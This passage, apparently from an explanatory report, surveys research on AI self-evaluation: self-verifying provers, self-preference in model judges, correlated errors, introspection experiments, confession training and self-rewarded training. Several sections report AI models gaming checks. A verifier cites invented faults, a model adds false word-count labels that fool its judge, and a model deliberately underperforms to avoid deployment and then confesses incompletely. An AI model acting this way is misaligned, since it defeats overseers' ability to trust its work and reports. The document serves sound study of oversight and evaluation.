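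The company DeepSeek had mathematicians score sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier model to predict those scores. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing invented faults. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians grade some of the verifier's reviews and trained another model to check whether the faults they described were real.

Next, they trained a proof-writing model to grade itself. For each proof, it also wrote a review and a score, and its reward was

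$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score and $m$ is the quality of its review. If the review is otherwise sound, so that $m = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In training, the model is rewarded more for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming that it succeeded, and still more for fixing it. The trained model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own assessment.

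For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed its own checks, and it usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete. In the last two rounds of training, automatic scoring replaced the mathematicians entirely. Spot checks showed that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement, though by then the verifier had been trained on expert scores.

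Training a model to check its own answers can also improve its first answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), adding this training raised a small Qwen model's average accuracy on six tests from 20.2% to 22.7%.

Rewarding correct final answers teaches many reasoning models to reconsider their work. In Tsui's test, these models had almost no blind spot for their own errors, and some corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in users' messages. They often notice a mistake partway through a reply and change their approach.

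Language models correct themselves much less after they have settled on an answer. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), reasoning models that review a finished answer mostly comment on it without making real changes. When instructions drew out fuller reflection, the models fixed 69.3% of the cases in which self-correction had previously failed, so they had some ability to correct themselves that they had not been using.

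*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on examples with more reflection mainly improved models' first answers and did little to help them correct wrong ones. Examples in which reflection repaired an error worked no better than those in which it only confirmed a right answer. These results seem to conflict with Tsui's training experiment, which measured something different. Tsui planted an error and recorded whether the model recovered, whereas *First Try Matters* examined answers the models had reached themselves, which may contain more errors they can't recognise.

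Reasoning training may also make a separate self-check less useful. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that models with this training gained less from checking their own answers, but gained more when the solver and the checker came from different model families. A second look by the same model may find little because, while writing its answer, the model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise.

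## Do models favour their own work when they grade it?

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost at least $5,000. A model used as a judge often grades its own answers alongside those of other models. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from others.

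### Separating bias from quality

A model that usually prefers its own answers may write better ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) therefore compared models' verdicts with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether models favour their own work. A controlled test was difficult because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

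Even with plenty of data, comparing win rates can mislead. Suppose a model compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and experts have already picked the better answer to each.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better (70 questions) | 66 | 4 | 94% |
| The rival's answer is better (30 questions) | 9 | 21 | 70% |

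The judge picks its own answer 75 times. That looks like a large bias next to an even split, and a small one next to the experts' 70. A better measure compares the two rows:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{picks own} \mid \text{own is better}) - P(\text{picks other} \mid \text{other is better}).$$

In this example, the bias is 24 percentage points. A judge that made mistakes in 10% of cases, whoever wrote the better answer, would have a bias of 0. It would pick its own answer only 66 times, so a comparison of win rates would wrongly suggest that it underrates its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses trusted judgements to separate a judge's bias from the quality of its answers.

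This measure still can't show why a judge favours itself. On factual questions, much of what looks like self-preference may come from the judge making the same mistake when it grades as when it answered. If the boy with the carrying problem had to choose between his 3191 and the correct 4803, he would pick 3191 even if he thought a classmate had written it. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judging errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, from judging biases, which come from features unrelated to quality. To measure biases such as a liking for long or confident answers, it counts only cases that the judge got right before the irrelevant feature was added.

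### Twenty models and equally good answers

Yang and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality altogether. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, most of which asked for information, explanations or pieces of writing. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

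Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, without being told who wrote them. It judged every pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of similar answers.

Yang and colleagues define the bias of model $i$ as

$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}},$$

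where $\rho_i$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer both times. The baseline $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ comes from pairs of other models' answers. The researchers name one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times. The table shows six of the 20 models.

| Model | Picks its own both times | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
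| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

When grading answers, eight models favoured their own, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no significant bias.

A difference near zero can also mean that a model hardly judges at all. Llama-3.2-3B picked the target both times in only 0.7% of pairs, whether or not the target was its own answer. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time, but Llama-3.2-3B did so only 51% of the time. Most of the 13 competent judges were still biased, though not consistently towards themselves.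 Six favoured themselves and four favoured others, all by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral.

These figures are less certain because the two judges used to decide which answers were equally good often disagreed. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, twice the margin that counted as a tie. Human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose close cases for this test, and their main results also held with stricter and looser margins.

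The second concerns the baseline. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistent verdicts but doesn't remove general preferences for a certain length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair of other models' answers can be the target, so the baseline averages about half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its verdict. A judge that likes long answers will therefore have the same baseline as one that likes short answers, if both are equally consistent. If the first also writes long answers, it will still seem to favour itself after the subtraction, so the result can't separate a preference for its own work from a preference for its own style.

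### Recognition, style and probability

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They had models compare summaries of news articles and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. When they trained a model to recognise its own summaries, it became better at doing so and its preference for them grew.

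*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes this evidence as correlational and points out other explanations. A model may write in a certain style because it considers that style good, and it would then prefer the style in anyone's work. The paper's own experiments changed what models believed about their identity. When the researchers convinced one model that it was another, it favoured the other model's name and company. This shows that a belief about identity can cause favouritism when names are visible, but it doesn't explain why a judge would prefer its own answers when nobody has told it who wrote them.

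Another explanation is that judges favour text they find probable. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\Big),$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the judge assigns to the $i$th of $N$ words, given the words before it. If it gives every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model writes by drawing words according to its own probabilities, so its own text usually has low perplexity. As Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) puts it, such text "reads as fluent and correct to itself".

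If recognition causes the bias, a judge should overrate only text that it takes to be its own, but if probability causes it, the judge should overrate any text with low perplexity. In 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found the second pattern. Most of the judges they tested rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did, whether or not the judges had written them.

Probability could also help explain why some models prefer other models' work. A judge may assign higher probability to another model's answers than to its own if that model writes more plainly and predictably. Yang and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so their results can't test this.

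### Models judging people's work

Comparing a model's writing with a person's may be a harder test of the judge's preference, because the two can differ more than two models' writing does. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study of hiring in which language models chose between résumés. The models preferred their own résumés to those written by people even after the researchers controlled for quality, with a bias of 68% to 88% across major models. Comparisons with other models' résumés gave more mixed results, much like those of Yang and colleagues. An employer who screens applications with a model could therefore favour applicants who used the same model to write theirs.

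Epoch AI found a similar preference when it tested newer models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but the models still preferred their own output to better human work.

Choosing the worse answer is a mistake, so this result doesn't depend on finding equally good answers. But either self-preference or poor judgement could cause that mistake. In Epoch's previous round of tests, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a chart. The model's chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was simple. A model that doesn't see why clutter is a problem will make cluttered charts and also prefer them, which is the dual burden that Kruger and Dunning described in people.

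### Is a different model an independent judge?

Having a different model do the grading helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Some of the extra agreement may arise because certain wrong options are tempting to any reader, but models from the same company or with the same design agreed more.

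Shared mistakes can distort a ranking even if the judge has no preference for any model. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It grades two models that each get 70 right. One model is related to the judge, and the two are both wrong on 15 questions, giving the same wrong answer to nine of them. The other model's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

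| | Related model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 65 | 56 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 9 | 2 |
| Score from the judge | 74 | 58 |

The judge scores the related model 16 points higher, although the two models are equally good. It accepts more of the related model's wrong answers and rejects fewer of that model's right ones.

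To measure similarity between models, one has to allow for their accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues use

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much they would agree if their errors were independent. In the full version, they calculate agreement from the probabilities that the models give each option. In the example above, the judge gives the same answer as the related model to 74% of questions, against 58% expected by chance, so $\kappa$ is 0.38. For the unrelated model it is 0.

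Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, finding an independent judge among the best models will become harder. Similarity also seems to matter in models that handle both images and text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every such judge tested favoured its own output. Judges within a family of models based on Qwen also favoured one another's output in nine of 12 pairings.

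Models can become related through their training data, because many developers train a new model on text written by an existing one. If the existing model or a close relative later judges the new one, it may reward habits the new model learned from that text. Dawei Li and colleagues named this *preference leakage* in 2025. They examined three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one derives from the other, or both belong to the same family. As Tech Times notes, most companies don't disclose where their training data come from, so outsiders can't easily check for preference leakage.

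MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that shows how a judge can fail to notice a trait it shares with the model it is judging. Researchers trained some models to have an odd behaviour involving Italian food and others to have one involving submarines. They then built auditing tools, called oracles, that describe in words what is happening inside a model. They made one oracle from a model with the Italian food behaviour, one from a model with the submarine behaviour, and a control from a model with neither. A language model read the oracles' descriptions and tried to work out the hidden behaviour.

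| Oracle built from | Detection of Italian food behaviour | Detection of submarine behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Model with neither behaviour | about 0.65 | about 0.7 |
| Model with the Italian food behaviour | about 0.19 | about 0.7 |
| Model with the submarine behaviour | about 0.57 | about 0.03 |

Each oracle was good at finding the behaviour it didn't share and poor at finding the one it did. This held for all seven methods of training in the behaviour. The oracles started from closely related models, so a judge can find a fault in a model very similar to itself, as long as it doesn't share that fault. But these were small models with deliberately planted behaviours, whereas nobody knows beforehand which judges share an ordinary blind spot.

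### Hiding the author, adding judges and supplying answers

Removing the author's name is easy and prevents favouritism based on names, but it leaves the author's style and mistakes in place. The judges in Yang and colleagues' experiment saw only "Response A" and "Response B", and eight of them still favoured their own answers.

Yang and colleagues had four of the models with a positive bias compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, without noticeably harming the models' ability to recognise clearly better answers. Much of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Asking judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

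A panel of judges limits the influence of any one model's self-preference. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues reported that three smaller models from different companies, voting together, matched human verdicts better than GPT-4 did alone, at less than a seventh of the cost. A panel helps less with other mistakes when its members tend to make the same ones.

| Panel | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Wrong verdicts if half of each judge's errors are common to all |
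|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0% | 10% |

Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right, unless someone has checked how often its members are wrong together.

Reference answers give the judge information that it may lack or fail to use. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions twice each, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to work through the problem first reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem before it saw the answers, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced them to three. Because GPT-4 wrote these references itself, they could help only with problems it could solve.

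In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues tested model judges on harder questions, using 1,200 model answers that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Judges could look reliable overall but did much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them correct reference answers written by people reduced this problem. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the human markers more often than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

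Someone still has to write those references, and many tasks have no single right answer. Judges can also remain biased when they have references. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, every judge favoured its own output with and without them.

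## What can a system know about itself that an outside judge cannot?

An outside judge usually sees only a system's behaviour, while the system also contains the internal states that led to it. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. If a system has this kind of access to its doubts or shortcuts, its self-evaluation could contain information that a judge can't get elsewhere.

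### What people know about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, people name a cause that seems plausible, much as an observer would.

*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing that all four were identical. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, but none of them gave its position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested that position had mattered, nearly all of them denied it. The experimenters could see the effect because they had counted many people's choices. Each shopper made only one choice and couldn't know what she would have picked if the pairs had been in a different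 order.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this case doesn't show introspection to be untrustworthy, because sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that one pair looked better to her without knowing why. Earlier critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of another of Nisbett's experiments found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

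People may also know some things about themselves better than others do. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would be the better judges of their own hard-to-observe traits, such as a tendency to feel anxious, while others would be better at judging traits that people badly want to have, such as intelligence. To test this, Vazire compared how accurately people rated themselves with how accurately their friends and relatives rated them. Vazire explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that it is hard to say how much self-knowledge people have without such a comparison.

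In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's self-ratings on the desirable traits had almost no relationship to reality, with some people overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. Friends and relatives often gave even higher ratings than people gave themselves, but they rated the most intelligent people highest. Like Ben's confidence in his test answers, the friends' and relatives' ratings were too high overall but in roughly the right order. Vazire advises trusting a person's own account of their emotional life.

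### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A correct self-report doesn't prove that a system has access to information an outside judge lacks. In an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan (2025), a language model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that later work traced this success to cues in the sentence that any reader could use.

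In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same record. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model does on new tasks, it is probably using information that the record doesn't contain. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked for the second letter of the first model's continuation. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

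| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain why it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training examples did not close the gap. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and built-in tendencies. One model might then predict itself better than the other predicts it for reasons unrelated to introspection.

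A second experiment partly answers this objection. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without training it on any questions about its new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model makes these predictions by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. That would explain why models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, since a story is too long to work out this way. The ability is also of limited use for finding errors, because a model can correctly predict its answer without knowing that the answer is wrong.

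The models had no advantage over other models in predicting one of their own biases. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. People also often see a bias in others that they miss in themselves.

A test of models' knowledge of language also gave a negative result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

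### Training models to explain themselves

A language model produces text through a long series of calculations on lists of numbers called *activations*. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe these calculations, and used experiments to find the correct descriptions. In one kind of experiment, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded how its answer changed. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model still chose the same option.

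The table shows how often three models gave an exactly correct description of what would happen to Qwen3-8B's answers.

| Model giving the description | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but it actually changed the answer in about half of all cases. Qwen needed outside measurements of its behaviour to learn to describe that behaviour well.

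A closely related model can have much the same access. In a third task, models described what kinds of text activated particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another better when their activations are more similar. A closely related model may therefore give good explanations, but it is also more likely to share the mistakes of the model it explains.

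### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models could report on their activations without special training. The study used a three-step method called *concept injection*.

1. The researcher records a model's activations when a prompt asks about a word such as "bread", then subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
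2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the bread pattern to the model's activations while it processes the question and replies.

A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own reply, as any reader could. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the models Anthropic had released to the public never reported one.

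Lindsey also showed that such access can mislead a model. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional, apparently because it had checked those earlier activations.

Later experiments suggest that models often detect a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best injection point for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice that something has happened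 and then make up a plausible explanation. Injection also led Qwen to make some absurd claims. In one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

Models may not even detect that the disturbance is internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection anyway. When asked to choose between "changed prompt", "changed activations" and "no change", they could not reliably tell the first two apart. Their reports may therefore reflect only that something was unusual.

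Evidence also suggests that models can detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found internal components that make a model answer "no" by default, and others that suppress this default when they detect an injection. Removing a model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its rate of false reports from 0% to 7.3%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found components that influence these reports, and interprets them as a functional form of metacognition.

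An outside judge can sometimes read a model's activations better than the model can report them. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, while a simple probe of its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe was already 98.3% accurate, but the model was only guessing. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. Still, anyone with a copy of a model can read its activations, so they are not private in the way that a person's hunger is.

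### Testing self-knowledge through choices

Hampton tested monkeys' self-knowledge by letting them decline a memory test. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a similar approach with language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has answered earlier questions. It then decides whether to answer each new question itself or hand it to the teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible.

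Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The team will get about 50 right if the model delegates at random, but about 75 if the model can predict exactly which questions it would get wrong and delegates only those.

Most of the models Ackerman tested were far from this ideal. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between a model's decisions and whether it had answered the same questions correctly before was never above 0.3, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

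The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. Ackerman showed models a question they had answered before, told them that their answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one, without showing them the original answer. To succeed, a model must work out what it said before and avoid saying it again. Because models sometimes change their answers by chance, Ackerman also measured how often they did so after a message that their response had been "lost in transmission". The score is

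$$\frac{c-b}{1-b},$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that change in the game and $b$ is the share that change after the neutral message. A model that changes 60% of its answers in the game and 20% otherwise scores 0.5, which is about as well as the best models did. For three OpenAI models, simpler strategies such as random guessing could not explain the results.

These games avoid the problem that a model can imitate human descriptions of introspection. They also show that a model can have a signal of its own uncertainty without using it well. For some models, the probabilities they had earlier given to possible answers were a better predictor of their decisions to delegate than whether their earlier answers were correct, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. These models acted on their uncertainty to some extent, but it was an imperfect guide to their errors.

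### Rewarding models for admitting misconduct

Like the shoppers, language models often give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option on new questions, but their explanations did not reliably reveal the influence of this pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in questions, models used them but acknowledged using them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

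A model might not mention an influence on its behaviour because it can't detect that influence, or because training never rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to provide that reward. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, then wrote a "confession" listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed each one. A separate model scored the confession only for honesty. This score didn't affect the reward for the original answer, so GPT-5 Thinking could cheat on a task, admit it and still be rewarded for both the answer and the confession.

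Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those with no misconduct. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, but the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences that did not have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model reported nearly all its failures in them.

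Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this result by comparing how often lying and honesty earn the reward. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, honesty earns the reward more often when the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. That is likely when the model has information about how it cheated, because it can point to the evidence. Checking one specific admission is also easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

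This argument is weaker when a judge can't easily check a denial. If a model says that complicated work contains no shortcuts, checking the claim may be as hard as checking the work. Confessions can also be incomplete. In one test, the instructions said that a model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model was less likely to fully admit that it had deliberately done badly. Often it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

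According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model disclose an error it doesn't know about. The boy with the carrying problem could honestly say that he had added every column correctly. A judge without an answer key, like the one in OpenAI's training, might reward him for saying so unless it could do the sum itself.

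## What happens when a model is trained on its own grades?

If the boy with the carrying problem practised by grading his own sums and copying the ones he marked correct, he would only get faster at adding wrongly. Developers still train language models in a similar loop, because answer keys are expensive and many tasks have none.

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model scores the answers.
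3. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, either by having the model imitate them or by using the scores as rewards.
4. The updated model starts again from step 1.

Training a model on its own grades adds no new information about the world, so any improvement must come from knowledge the model already had but did not use reliably.

### What a model's own checking is worth

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much the scores in step 2 help. They define the *generation-verification gap* as the gain in quality from reweighting or filtering a model's outputs by a verifier's scores:

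$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

The model $f$ writes the answers, and the verifier $g$ gives each one a score $\hat{u}_g$. The function $w$ turns scores into weights, such as 1 for answers to keep and 0 for the rest, and $J$ is average true quality. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. It then checks them and keeps 70, of which 49 are right. Accuracy is 70% among the kept answers, compared with 60% among all the answers, so the gap is 10 points. The *relative gap* divides this by the room for improvement, 40 points, which gives 25%. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and average the results.

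Song and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on maths problems. The smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one. With some scoring methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gap did not. Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. In four Qwen-1.5 models of very different sizes, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, and the models became less likely to get a problem right at least once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models could not recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

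On trivia questions, the gap was below 1 point for every model, since a model that has never learned a fact can't recognise it either. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The difference usually closed with more training. A model may therefore be able to check facts it has half learned. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer and accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

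### Rewards without an answer key

An *intrinsic reward* is a training reward computed only from the model's own outputs or confidence. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes one by majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which training treats as correct. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

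Suppose two models each work out 2975 + 1828 eight times. The correct answer is 4803.

| Answer | Times model A gives it | Reward | Times model B gives it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4803 (correct) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3191 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4793 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4703 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |

All eight of model A's rewards match what an answer key would give. Six of model B's eight rewards are wrong, because four wrong answers earn a reward and two right answers don't. Training then makes model B more likely to answer 3191 and less likely to answer 4803.

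*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a majority can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less probable one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a vote of eight picks the wrong answer 29% of the time, counting each tie as half an error, and a vote of 64 does so only about 5% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, more votes make the pseudo-label worse, and a vote of 64 is wrong about 95% of the time.

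Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, rewards *self-certainty*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_i\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probabilities for the $i$th of $n$ words, $U$ spreads probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of two words, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

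### The gains

Both methods produced large improvements without any labels. Zuo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B practise on the AIME 2024 competition problems without seeing the answers, and its accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what training with the true answers achieved. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so training had taught it more than to repeat its first pseudo-labels.

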